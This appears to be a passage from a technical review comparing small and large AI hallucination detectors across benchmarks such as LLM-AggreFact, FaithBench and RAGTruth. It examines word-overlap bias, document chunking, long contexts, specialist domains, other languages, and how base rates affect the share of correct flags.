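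Small general models improved too, so size doesn't explain this reversal. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 0.75 to 0.86, almost as large a gain as GPT-4's. The DeBERTa models had probably learned the annotators' habits, including their mistakes, and lost points once those mistakes no longer counted as correct. Here too, the experts re-examined only claims on which a group of language models that included GPT-4 and Llama 3 disagreed with the original label.

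Contamination could also affect the scores, because the labels of LLM-AggreFact are public. Do Rosario and Atef acknowledge that the models they tested may have seen the labels in training, as do Hobbs and Hinson. Nahum and colleagues note that a model that had memorised the labels would reproduce the wrong ones and should lose points when researchers correct them. The general models gained points instead, so they probably hadn't memorised the labels wholesale. A smaller effect is still possible, and the result isn't evidence about the models of 2026.

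### Summaries on which detectors disagree

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from difficult cases. Most of the team worked at Vectara, which makes the HHEM detectors. They took summaries by ten language models and chose the passages whose summaries five existing detectors most often disagreed on. Human annotators then labelled 660 summaries, using two extra categories, "benign" for additions that are true or reasonable and "questionable" for cases on which readers may differ. Most annotators were specialists, but their agreement was sometimes no better than chance until they discussed their labels.

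Every detector scored close to 50%, partly because of how the summaries were selected. If half of a group of detectors pass a summary and half flag it, half of them are right whatever the true label. GPT-4 Turbo and the MiniCheck models were not used in the selection, so their scores are more informative. GPT-4 Turbo reached 57.7%, and MiniCheck's RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Flan-T5 versions reached 55.0%, 55.0% and 50.5%. On these summaries, GPT-4 Turbo was hardly more reliable than two classifiers with 355 million parameters.

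Large models had a much clearer advantage in a later test by some of the same researchers. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) left out the benign and questionable summaries and added three more ordinary collections.

| Detector | Average of the three other collections | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 79.4% | 55.7% |
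| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.0% | 66.6% |
| o3-mini (size undisclosed) | 77.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o (size undisclosed) | 80.2% | 65.9% |

The small detector matches the large models on ordinary summaries but trails them by 10 to 13 points on disputed ones. The prompt accounts for some of this gap. With a different prompt, the three large models scored between 58.8% and 63.3% on FaithBench.

Removing the debatable cases seems to have widened the gap here too. GPT-4o's score rose from 56.3% to 62.5% with nearly the same prompt in both studies, while the score of MiniCheck's RoBERTa version stayed at 55.0%. The set of articles also changed slightly, so the comparison isn't exact.

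Small detectors did better when Llama-3.3-70B first split the summaries into claims. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rose to 60.1%. HHEM-2.1-Open, which has only 110 million parameters, rose from 52.6% to 66.7%, slightly above GPT-4o's 65.3% on the same claims. HHEM had helped to select the disputed summaries, which probably lowered its score when it judged them whole.

Tamber and colleagues also gave the large models the human labels for nine other summaries of the same article. This raised o3-mini's score on FaithBench to 84.0%. The annotators' decisions were therefore fairly predictable, and part of the difficulty for detectors was predicting which additions and omissions these annotators would accept.

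## Why are faithful paraphrases flagged and small errors missed?

Detectors often flag a correct claim that uses few of the document's words, and often pass an incorrect one that copies most of them. An invented news item illustrates both mistakes:

> Harlow Foods sued Brent Packaging on Monday over a shipment of faulty cartons. The cartons had leaked, which may have cost Harlow two million pounds in sales.

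One model might summarise the passage as "Leaky cartons have led Harlow Foods to take Brent Packaging to court." The passage supports the whole sentence, but the only consecutive words they share are the company names. Another model might write "Brent Packaging sued Harlow Foods on Monday over a shipment of faulty cartons." Every word of this comes from the passage, but it reverses who sued whom.

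A simple measure of shared wording is

word overlap = pairs of neighbouring words in the claim that also occur in the document ÷ all such pairs in the claim

The correct rewording shares 2 of its 11 word pairs with the passage (18%). The false near-copy shares 9 of 12 (75%), because swapping the names changes only three pairs. A detector that treated shared wording as a sign of support would get both claims wrong.

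### Sorting claims by word overlap

Godbole and Jia tested whether real detectors behave this way. They used the five detectors from their comparison of flagged claims: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, and the Flan-T5 and RoBERTa versions of MiniCheck. OpenAI does not disclose the sizes of the two GPT models. They divided their 14 datasets into five groups by task: summaries, checks of model answers, Wikipedia sentences, long answers to questions, and text written from structured data. Within each group, they sorted the claims into five bins by word overlap and calculated each detector's keep rate and catch rate in each bin.

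All five detectors raised more false alarms on supported claims that shared few words with the source, and missed more unsupported claims that shared many. The second effect was especially strong for summaries and long answers, where the detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source.

When people use a detector to choose between writing models, a model that copies sentences and occasionally garbles one could look more faithful than a model that rewords everything correctly.

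The experiment doesn't prove that wording causes the errors, because overlap is correlated with other kinds of difficulty. An unsupported claim that copies nearly everything usually contains only one small error, which a human reader might miss too. A supported claim with little overlap often draws a conclusion rather than just replacing words. Godbole and Jia also assumed that the human labels were accurate, but Seo and colleagues found that many "unsupported" labels in AggreFact-CNN are questionable. If near-copies account for many of those labels, some of the apparent misses were correct. However, AggreFact-CNN is only one of six datasets in the summary group, so label errors there are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

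Experiments that edit the text come closer to testing the cause. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that scores from some automatic measures changed more after harmless edits than after corrections of factual errors. Adding innocuous sentences with no real content to a summary raised its score on most of the measures. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify cases that surface features alone could settle, and every measure did much worse on the remaining cases.

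The most robust method tested was a prompt to ChatGPT, but it probably relied more on facts learned in training than on the source. That is a different fault, because such a detector would tend to mark "Athens is the capital of Greece" as supported whatever the document contained.

### Why a detector might learn to rely on wording

Shared wording is often a useful clue that an answer is faithful. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) analysed 15,443 pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers from PHANTOM, a benchmark built on US company filings. The median overlap with the source, measured in three-word sequences, was 54.5% for faithful answers and 33.8% for hallucinated ones. A model trained on such data could therefore lower its error rate just by rating answers that copy more as more likely to be faithful.

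But the faithful answers fall into two clusters, one of near-quotations and a smaller one of loose paraphrases. A quarter of the faithful answers have an overlap of 15% or less, which is lower than that of most hallucinated answers. A detector that flagged every answer with an overlap below 24% would catch only a quarter of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flag more than a quarter of the faithful ones. Raising the cut-off to 45% would catch three quarters of the hallucinated answers but wrongly flag even more faithful ones.

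A detector can also learn from its training labels to flag synonyms. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes a detector for errors in Sinhala-to-English translations. Its training labels came from an automatic comparison with a reference translation, which marked some harmless substitutions, such as "stated" for "said", as hallucinations. The detector doesn't reliably accept synonyms, and it can also flag words that English grammar requires but the Sinhala sentence leaves out. The researchers noticed these patterns by inspecting examples and had no human labels to measure how common they were. Translation is a different task from checking a claim against a document, but the same cause would apply to both, and a larger model trained on the same labels could also learn to flag synonyms.

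MiniCheck's training examples use nearly identical documents, which should discourage it from relying on shared words. Its RoBERTa version started from another detector, AlignScore, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the extra training changed. Godbole and Jia measured the figures below on two sets of news summaries from the development portion of LLM-AggreFact. Summaries in AggreFact-CNN tend to copy from the article, while those in AggreFact-XSum paraphrase heavily.

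| Dataset | Detector | Misses | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | AlignScore | 93.2% | 1.5% | 52.6% |
| AggreFact-CNN | MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 66.1% | 14.8% | 59.6% |
| AggreFact-XSum | AlignScore | 44.9% | 25.1% | 65.0% |
| AggreFact-XSum | MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 26.4% | 40.4% | 66.6% |

AlignScore passed almost everything on the CNN summaries. The extra training made the detector stricter and somewhat better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. On the XSum summaries, balanced accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, so the training mostly replaced misses with false alarms.

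Some errors that look like these have other causes. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) examined the mistakes of a lightweight entailment model. The unfaithful summaries it missed differed from faithful ones by a single altered fact, but the researchers had shortened the documents, removing the passage needed to check that fact. Its false alarms on question answering were mostly bare answers such as "two" or "Queen Margrethe II", which give a detector very little to compare with the document.

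### GPT-4 Turbo made the same mistakes

Based on the error rates by dataset, GPT-4 Turbo had only part of the large advantage over the other models that we would expect if heavy reliance on wording were mainly a weakness of small models.

| | GPT-4 Turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | MiniCheck, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, AggreFact-CNN | 71.2% | 69.5% | 59.3% | 66.1% |
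| False alarms, AggreFact-CNN | 2.2% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| Misses, AggreFact-XSum | 21.4% | 25.3% | 36.6% | 26.4% |
| False alarms, AggreFact-XSum | 27.7% | 28.4% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Misses, average of 14 datasets | 34.1% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 24.4% |
| False alarms, average of 14 datasets | 12.1% | 16.0% | 23.8% | 29.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo missed 71% of the unsupported CNN summaries and wrongly flagged only 2% of the supported ones. With the same threshold, it missed 21% of the unsupported XSum summaries, which are heavily reworded, and wrongly flagged 28% of the supported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's error rates changed in almost the same way.

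Small detectors were therefore no worse than GPT-4 Turbo at catching errors in copied text. All four did badly, and the percentages are consistent with a set of 59 unsupported summaries, so the best and the worst differ by about seven summaries.

False alarms on reworded text depend more on the detector. The RoBERTa version wrongly flagged 40% of the supported XSum summaries, far more than GPT-4 Turbo. The Flan-T5 version raised slightly fewer false alarms than GPT-4 Turbo but missed many more errors. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B came within 2.4 points of GPT-4 Turbo's balanced accuracy on XSum. The two smallest models' higher average false-alarm rates also come partly from splitting documents into chunks, which can separate the pieces of evidence a claim needs.

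*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that newer large models still often accept a passage as support for a claim because it is on the same topic. The study tested commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 (sizes undisclosed), on legal citations, some of which the researchers had altered. The models caught nearly all the citations to the wrong case, but did much worse on citations to the wrong passage of the right case. They caught 36.5% to 60.6% of the hardest of these in court opinions and 51.5% to 82.7% in legal briefs.

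Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to high increased its catch rate on the hard cases from 48.5% to 59.8% in opinions and from 64.0% to 82.0% in briefs. Larger models tended to do better, but not predictably, and models that caught more bad citations also raised more false alarms. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (2025) reports similar results on summaries of long documents, where advanced systems still struggle with false alarms and with finding fine-grained errors.

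### One wrong detail in a news summary

Hobbs and Hinson describe a small error in an AI-drafted message from their company, which credited a lawyer with an appeal court decision he had written about but never litigated. The sentence read naturally, and nobody checked it before the message went out.

Their product tries to catch such errors by dividing a claim into parts and asking several models about each part. They don't disclose the sizes of those models, so the results are better evidence about the checking method than about model size. The next table compares the product with Reader A, one of the two decision models, which read each claim whole. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

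| Dataset | Detector | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Reader A | 21 of 57 | 13 of 501 | 509 of 558 |
| AggreFact-CNN | Product | 33 of 57 | 25 of 501 | 509 of 558 |
| AggreFact-XSum | Reader A | 205 of 273 | 67 of 285 | 423 of 558 |
| AggreFact-XSum | Product | 232 of 273 | 100 of 285 | 417 of 558 |
| WiCE | Reader A | 206 of 247 | 13 of 111 | 304 of 358 |
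| WiCE | Product | 229 of 247 | 32 of 111 | 308 of 358 |

On the CNN summaries, the product caught 12 more errors and raised 12 more false alarms, so both systems labelled 509 claims correctly. The product's balanced accuracy was still 9.3 points higher because unsupported summaries are rare in this dataset. For an editor who cares mainly about finding errors, that is an improvement, and 25 false alarms among 501 correct summaries are tolerable.

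The product correctly judged 15 CNN summaries that Reader A got wrong. In eight of these cases, it did better because it checked the summary one sentence at a time, which isolated a single wrong detail. Hobbs and Hinson report that the errors Reader A missed and the product caught were mostly swapped sides, wrong times or quantities, or a writer the article never named. This description is weaker evidence than the counts because AI agents read the error samples and no person checked their reading.

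A model can also find such details without dividing the summary. The frontier model, Reader C, read a sample of these summaries whole and came within about two points of the product's balanced accuracy. The product also uses Reader C on most claims, so some of its gain over Reader A probably comes from the stronger model.

The stricter method rejected more supported claims on the Wikipedia sentences in WiCE, where the product kept only 71% of them, compared with 88% for Reader A. The product labelled four more claims correctly overall, but its balanced accuracy was 3.9 points lower because supported claims are rarer in this dataset. On XSum, it kept 65% of the supported claims, compared with 77% for Reader A.

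AI agents also reviewed a sample of 30 of the product's errors on WiCE, again without a human check. Sixteen were supported claims that the product had rejected, mostly because of a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail. In nine of those 16 cases, both decision models had given the right answer when given the whole claim. If the agents' reading is correct, the component models often judged the paraphrase correctly, and the rules for combining their answers caused the false alarm.

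### Results by type of error

A single detail can be wrong in many ways, most of which barely change the word overlap. The examples below all start from the invented passage about the cartons.

| Type of error | Example | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | Brent Packaging sued Harlow Foods on Monday over a shipment of faulty cartons. | 75% |
| Wrong number | The cartons had leaked, which may have cost Harlow three million pounds in sales. | 85% |
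| Negation | Harlow Foods has not sued Brent Packaging over a shipment of faulty cartons. | 67% |
| Overstated certainty | The cartons had leaked, which cost Harlow two million pounds in sales. | 91% |
| Unsupported addition | Harlow Foods sued Brent Packaging on Monday over a shipment of faulty cartons from Poland. | 86% |

No one seems to have published how often detectors with fewer than ten billion parameters catch swapped names, negation, overstated certainty or unsupported additions when checking claims against a document. These rates can't be calculated from LLM-AggreFact because its labels don't record the type of error. Researchers could measure them fairly simply by introducing one error at a time into supported claims, though artificial errors may be easier to detect than natural ones.

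The only evidence for such detectors concerns numbers. *FRED* (2025) describes detectors trained to find and correct errors in text based on retrieved documents, including two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has about four billion parameters. On questions about financial reports and tables, both versions missed many wrong numbers, although the numbers they marked as wrong usually were. On more general material, the detectors in the study tended instead to flag correct text.

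Small models can do well on numbers in other settings. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), two models with eight billion parameters had trouble finding errors when given only a few examples. After further training, they improved markedly and did relatively well on wrong digits and units. They had no source document, so they looked for implausible text rather than comparing a claim with its evidence. The researchers suspect that simple rules could find many of these errors.

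One such rule, used in Hobbs and Hinson's product, did not work especially well. It compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. On the full benchmark, it caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones, about 0.5% of each kind, since the benchmark has far more supported claims. Rewording may be part of the problem too, because a fair summary can round "11,950" to "about 12,000" or add two figures that the document gives separately.

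Chen, Zhu and Wang give a fuller breakdown by type of error, but their detector was a prompted language model with no special training for the task. They had a model write nine types of false answers to questions about company filings, and a separate check confirmed that each answer was false. The share the detector missed varied widely by type.

| Type of error | Missed |
|---|---|
| Invented or wrong regulation | 5.3% |
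| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong name | 17.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Error in reasoning | 38.2% |

The exact figures are uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the original detector's accuracy on dates as 100%. But in both sets of results, the detector was more accurate on wrong numbers than on errors in reasoning.

This study also found that the detector caught small edits more often than large rewrites. In several categories, the false answers it missed shared fewer words with the source or the correct answer than those it caught. This conflicts with the word-overlap experiment, because a detector that simply relied on wording should miss the false answers that resemble the source.

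The kind of edit may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this directly. Changing "two million" to "three million" usually puts a figure into the claim that appears nowhere in the document, and a detector can flag that without interpreting the sentence. Swapping Harlow and Brent adds no new words, so the detector has to identify who did what. Many of the larger rewrites in the financial study were false inferences, which are hard to check however they are worded. This explanation also fits Phi-4-mini's poor results, because questions about financial tables often require a calculation, and the correct figure may not appear in the document.

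In the financial study, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 95.6% with a new prompt that asked the model to decide whether an answer was false before identifying the type of error. The share of reasoning errors identified as false rose from 68% to 95%. These gains are less impressive because about 89% of the answers were false, so a program that flagged everything would have been 89% accurate. The new prompt also let the model compare each answer with the correct one, which a detector in ordinary use doesn't have.

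### Amazon's less literal grounding check

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a detector as part of Bedrock, its service for running AI models. The detector gives each response a grounding score for how well a supplied source supports it, and blocks responses that score below a threshold the customer chooses. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two versions. The Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversation, and gives more consistent scores to responses that say the same thing in different words.

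AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends considering the Standard tier instead of the default Classic tier when strict checking "blocks too many valid responses" because they summarise or reason about the source rather than restate it. AWS is in effect acknowledging that false alarms on reworded text are a practical problem for customers.

Neither page gives error rates or the size of the underlying models, so they don't show how many false alarms the Standard tier removes or whether it misses more errors in return. A check that accepts reasonable inferences could also accept unreasonable ones. AWS's example of an ungrounded response nearly copies its source. The source gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and the response is "The capital of Japan is London". Both tiers are supposed to catch this, but the documentation doesn't include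 detection rates for less obvious swaps. AWS warns that the same response can receive different scores in the two tiers, and tells customers to retest their thresholds on their own data before switching.

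## Do long documents, specialist subjects and other languages defeat small detectors?

Long documents cause the most trouble when a small detector has to read them in pieces, and a longer input window fixes much of that. Small detectors can handle some specialist subjects if they are trained on them. In medicine and Korean finance, models with three to eight billion parameters have matched or beaten frontier models after such training. There is much less evidence about languages other than English.

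### Why a supported claim can fail in every piece

MiniCheck's original detectors read long documents in pieces, which is called chunking, and the highest score counts:

score for the document = highest score for any one piece

Splitting a long document into pieces and checking a claim against each one works if one piece contains all the evidence. Suppose page 4 of a company's annual report contains the sentence "The Leeds warehouse closed on 3 March after a fire damaged its roof", and page 61 contains "The warehouse reopened on 14 June with half its former staff". The claim is "The Leeds warehouse closed on 3 March and reopened on 14 June". The two pages together support the claim, but neither does alone. Even a detector that judges every piece correctly will therefore reject it.

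Splitting the claim into two facts would help here, provided the detector links "the warehouse" on page 61 to the one in Leeds. It wouldn't help with "The Leeds warehouse was closed for more than three months", because that is a single fact and checking it requires both dates.

The same thing happens when the evidence is in two documents and the detector checks each one separately. Joining the documents into one text avoids this, if the detector can read that much at once.

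Chunking can also cause misses. If a company announces a merger on page 4 and its board cancels it on page 61, the first chunk supports the claim that the merger will go ahead, and the highest-score rule discards the lower score from the second.

### The same detector with whole documents and with pieces

To isolate the effect of chunking, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B twice on the same claims, once with whole documents and once with the documents split into 500-token chunks. The table covers documents of more than 500 words. The averages are calculated from the published figures for 12 datasets.

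| Dataset | Keep rate, whole → pieces | Catch rate, whole → pieces | Balanced accuracy, whole → pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 84.4% → 63.3% | 86.5% → 90.6% | 85.5% → 76.9% |
| RAGTruth, business data from Yelp | 80.9% → 71.5% | 82.7% → 85.9% | 81.8% → 78.7% |
| ClaimVerify | 90.3% → 89.9% | 58.8% → 59.3% | 74.6% → 74.6% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 92.3% → 83.0% | 24.4% → 37.8% | 58.4% → 60.4% |
| Average of 12 | 86.5% → 79.3% | 64.3% → 69.0% | 75.4% → 74.2% |

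When documents were split into pieces, the detector labeled a smaller share of claims as supported on every dataset, with an average drop of about six percentage points. It raised more false alarms but also caught more errors, so its balanced accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The extra strictness helped on AggreFact-CNN, where the detector had been labeling almost every claim as supported.

The loss on WiCE was much larger. The keep rate for its Wikipedia sentences dropped by 21 points, probably because many of them combine details from different parts of a web page. ClaimVerify also has very long documents, but its scores hardly changed, perhaps because the evidence for each claim is usually in one place.

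On WiCE, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scores about 11 points higher than the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck, which processes documents in chunks. Chunking alone lowers the newer model's score by nearly nine points, so most of the improvement may have come from processing the whole document at once rather than from better judgement.

To find out whether scattered evidence was responsible, Godbole and Jia calculated how much word overlap each claim lost through chunking:

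overlap lost = overlap with the whole document − highest overlap with any one piece

In the warehouse example, the whole report contains 9 of the claim's 11 word pairs (82%) and page 4 contains 6 (55%), a loss of 27 points. Among claims that lost any overlap, chunking changed more than 10% of verdicts from "supported" to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets. Among claims that lost none, the rate was below 10% on 9 of the 11. Some of these verdicts were probably so borderline that any change to the input could have flipped them. But random flips would go in both directions, and fewer than 5% went from "unsupported" to "supported".

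Bouke found that splitting a text into five pieces made a MiniCheck detector worse at telling supported sentences from unsupported ones. On RAGTruth, its AUC fell from 0.831 with the whole text to 0.792 with the split text. A stricter threshold can't explain this drop, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

### Accuracy by document length

Hobbs and Hinson report how two commercial decision models did on documents of different lengths. Both models received the whole document.

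| Document length | Claims | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | 8,524 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| 200 to 399 words | 11,185 | 78.5% | 77.6% |
| 400 to 799 words | 6,056 | 74.2% | 73.9% |
| 800 words and over | 3,555 | 74.7% | 74.3% |

Balanced accuracy is about six points lower for the longest documents than for the shortest, but it doesn't fall further after the 400-to-799 band. Part of the decline may come from the mix of datasets, because each row averages only the eight or nine datasets with both labels at that length. REVEAL, for example, has short documents and is easy for most detectors.

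Document length is also a poor predictor of accuracy on a particular dataset. Reader A scores 85.8% on WiCE and 73.5% on ClaimVerify, although both have very long documents. Hobbs and Hinson's product, which divides each claim into parts, leads Reader A by 2.7 points on long documents and 0.8 points on short ones, but on WiCE it trails at every length. The sizes of Readers A and B are undisclosed, so these figures don't show whether length reduces accuracy more for small models than for large ones.

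Results conflict on whether hallucinations are harder to detect in longer company filings. In *PHANTOM*, Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) placed the evidence at different points in texts of up to 30,000 tokens and found that models without special training had severe difficulty. Chen, Zhu and Wang, who used the same benchmark, report that detection got worse as the texts grew and that fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model helped substantially. But in their own tests, the share of false answers that a prompted detector missed was unrelated to length. They looked only at misses, so longer texts could still cause more false alarms.

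### What a longer window fixes

Some detectors cut off the end of a long document instead of splitting it. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a lightweight classifier that reads 32,000 tokens at once with one limited to 8,000. The test used 337 model-written answers about stories, articles and government reports, with errors inserted into half of them. The inputs averaged 17,500 tokens, and 95% of them were too long for the 8,000-token model. That model caught 6% of the hallucinations, while the 32,000-token model caught 55%.

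It's odd that the first model caught so few, because a detector that can't find the evidence should flag more claims, as Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B did when documents were split into pieces. The answer comes after the document in the input, so truncation may have removed some of the answers too. If so, the comparison overstates the effect of the missing evidence.

The longer window slightly reduced performance on short texts. On RAGTruth, the model's F1 score for whole answers, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was 77.0%, compared with 79.2% for an existing detector with an 8,000-token window.

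A model with a long window may still fail to connect distant passages. In a separate test, the extended model could reliably use evidence about 2,000 tokens away but struggled beyond 4,000. The two sentences about the warehouse are 57 pages apart, which is probably too far for it to connect them. Liu, He and colleagues did not run a larger general model on the same long documents, so we don't know how much better one would do.

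Some methods check claims against both pieces of a document and its full text. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a system that divides a document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces and checks each claim at every scale. This takes at most 31 checks per claim, whatever the document's length, but one check requires a model that can read the whole text. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) proposes checking overlapping pieces first and then the full text, since a claim can be supported even if no single piece supports it.

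Long documents don't necessarily require a large model. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) adapts a BERT-type classifier, a small network for analysing text, to split a long input and combine information from the parts. On a dataset built for the study, the classifier did better than both earlier models of similar size and detectors based on large language models.

### Medicine, finance and tables

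A longer context window doesn't help a detector that misunderstands a technical term or draws the wrong conclusion from evidence it has read. The next table compares small detectors with larger models on specialist material. The medical scores come from *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) and from Bouke. The Korean scores come from *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), and the business data scores come from Godbole and Jia. Each row uses its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

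| Material | Small detector | Larger model | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | Med-V1, 3 billion, two versions: 72.8% and 73.2% | Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and others: 71.7% to 73.6% | Accuracy, three labels |
| Short factual answers, mostly medical | MiniCheck, under 1 billion: 0.647 | General model, 14 billion: 0.714 | AUC |
| Korean finance, no extra training | Qwen3-8B: 72.0% | GPT-5: 83.3%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 86.4% | Accuracy, two labels |
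| Korean finance, after training | Qwen3-8B: 89.6% | GPT-5, no extra training: 85.5% | Accuracy, four labels |
| Business data turned into prose | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B: 81.6% | GPT-4 Turbo: 84.7% | Balanced accuracy |

OpenAI and Google do not disclose the sizes of the GPT and Gemini models.

The medical results depend heavily on training. The two general models that became Med-V1 scored only 51.1% and 51.5% before Jin and colleagues trained them on 1.5 million examples. Each example paired a claim that GPT-4o-mini had written from a PubMed article with a related article, and a panel of three larger models voted on the label. MiniCheck had no such medical training and did worse than the 14-billion-parameter model in Bouke's test. But that material was hard for every method, and Bouke had shortened almost a quarter of the cases to fit a limit of 1,800 tokens.

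Med-V1's tie with the frontier models may partly reflect the limits of the test. Two annotators reviewed 100 errors by each of Med-V1's two versions and found that only 32 and 29 were real mistakes. In most of the others, the model's answer was also acceptable, and in a few the claim itself was badly written. If the frontier models lose points on the same cases, the scores can't show which model is best.

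In most of the real mistakes (22 of the 32 and 20 of the 29), the model understood the evidence but reached an invalid or self-contradictory conclusion. The rest came from misreading the source, overlooking evidence or lacking background knowledge. The test used only titles and abstracts, so a longer context window would not have prevented these mistakes. Jin and colleagues did not analyse the frontier models' errors in the same way, so it's unclear whether a larger model would have avoided them.

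More text does matter when the evidence is in the body of a paper. Jin and colleagues used Med-V1 to check citations in clinical guidelines, again giving it only titles and abstracts. Annotators confirmed 32 of 100 citations that it had flagged as contradicting their source. They rejected some of the others because the abstract did not contain enough information.

Structured data is a particular problem for the older small detectors. RAGTruth includes business descriptions that models wrote from Yelp data. Annotators found 3.5% of the claims in GPT-4's descriptions unsupported. As a detector, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 1.5% of the claims, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged 9.9% and MiniCheck's Flan-T5 version flagged 57.7%. The Flan-T5 version must therefore have flagged more than half of the supported claims.

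Chunking explains only a small part of this. When Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B read the same data in pieces, it flagged 17.9%, still far below 57.7%. The unfamiliar format is a more likely cause, since MiniCheck learned mainly from ordinary prose. Even Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B does poorly on harder claims about tables, as its low score on CoverBench showed.

The evidence on legal documents is thinner. Liu, He and colleagues note that contracts are often 15,000 to 30,000 tokens long, but their test set didn't include any. The tests of legal citations in the previous section used commercial models of undisclosed size. Neither study compares a small detector with a larger model on legal text.

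### Other languages

Cho and colleagues tested detectors on 808 answers from simulated conversations about Korean financial documents. Half were faithful and half contained a hallucination, usually made by slightly editing a correct answer. Without extra training, larger models did better. Qwen3 scored 72.0% with 8 billion parameters, 75.6% with 14 billion and 77.5% with 32 billion. Llama 3.1 scored 53.7% with 8 billion and 70.0% with 70 billion. The smaller Llama caught 96% of the hallucinations because it flagged nearly every answer, including about 88% of the faithful ones.

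Qwen3-8B outscored GPT-5 when it was trained on examples with written reasons. The detectors also had to recognise whether a refusal to answer was justified, which brought the number of labels to four. Qwen3-8B rose from 68.8% to 89.6% after training on 2,624 examples with written reasons, and to 82.2% when it learned the labels alone. GPT-5 scored 85.5%. The training and test documents came from different institutions, but the researchers had created the errors in much the same way, so Qwen3-8B had practice with the kinds of error in the test that GPT-5 did not have.

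Larger versions of Qwen3 missed fewer wrong numbers and altered qualifiers, but misused financial terms were hard to detect at every size, with little improvement even at 32 billion parameters. Cho and colleagues conclude that detecting these errors requires specialist knowledge. Training a detector on the subject may therefore help more than using a moderately larger general model.

The test combines Korean with a particular subject and a conversational format, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the language. But designing a model for Korean is evidently not enough, since two such models, with 30 and 32 billion parameters, scored 53.3% and 71.7%, both below Qwen3-32B.

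Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, trained detectors for 30 European languages on artificial errors. They used these detectors to measure how often models of different sizes hallucinate, not how well detectors of different sizes work. The detectors flagged at least one hallucination in up to 60% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers, with the highest rate in Icelandic. But the rate could also be high there because the detector raises more false alarms in Icelandic. Researchers need human-labelled answers in each language to tell which explanation is right.

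## When is a small detector good enough to use?

Error rates alone don't settle whether a detector is good enough. The answer also depends on how many of the claims are unsupported to begin with. This share, called the base rate, largely determines how many of the detector's flags are correct:

share of flags that are correct = u × catch rate ÷ [u × catch rate + (1 − u) × (1 − keep rate)]

where u is the share of claims that are unsupported. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, averaged over the 14 datasets of Godbole and Jia, has a keep rate of 84.0% and a catch rate of 69.4%. The table applies those two rates to 1,000 claims.

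| Unsupported claims | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 139 | 61 | 128 | 52% |
| 80 (8%) | 56 | 24 | 147 | 27% |
| 20 (2%) | 14 | 6 | 157 | 8% |

The top row is close to LLM-AggreFact as a whole, where 22% of claims are unsupported, and the middle row matches RAGTruth. The bottom row is realistic for a careful writing model. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the newest models from four large companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on Vectara's summarisation leaderboard in October 2026. Those rates are for whole summaries, so if a summary has four sentences, 6.5% is a little under 2% of sentences.

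The detector has the same balanced accuracy, 76.7%, in all three rows. But when 98% of the claims are supported, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are errors. At this detector's detection and false-alarm rates, most flags are wrong whenever fewer than about 19% of the claims are unsupported.

A detector with a better score can still raise many false alarms. Reader A, the commercial decision model of undisclosed size that Hobbs and Hinson tested, has a balanced accuracy of 85.8% on RAGTruth. It caught about 1,000 of the 1,269 unsupported claims but also flagged about 1,100 supported ones, so more than half of its flags were wrong.

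Frontier models also raise many false alarms when unsupported claims are rare. Reader C, also of undisclosed size, keeps 79.7% of supported claims and catches 79.5% of unsupported ones. With 20 unsupported claims in 1,000, it would catch 16 of them, two more than Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, but raise 199 false alarms. At that base rate and with its current catch rate, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B would have to keep 98.6% of supported claims, up from 84%, for half of its flags to be correct.

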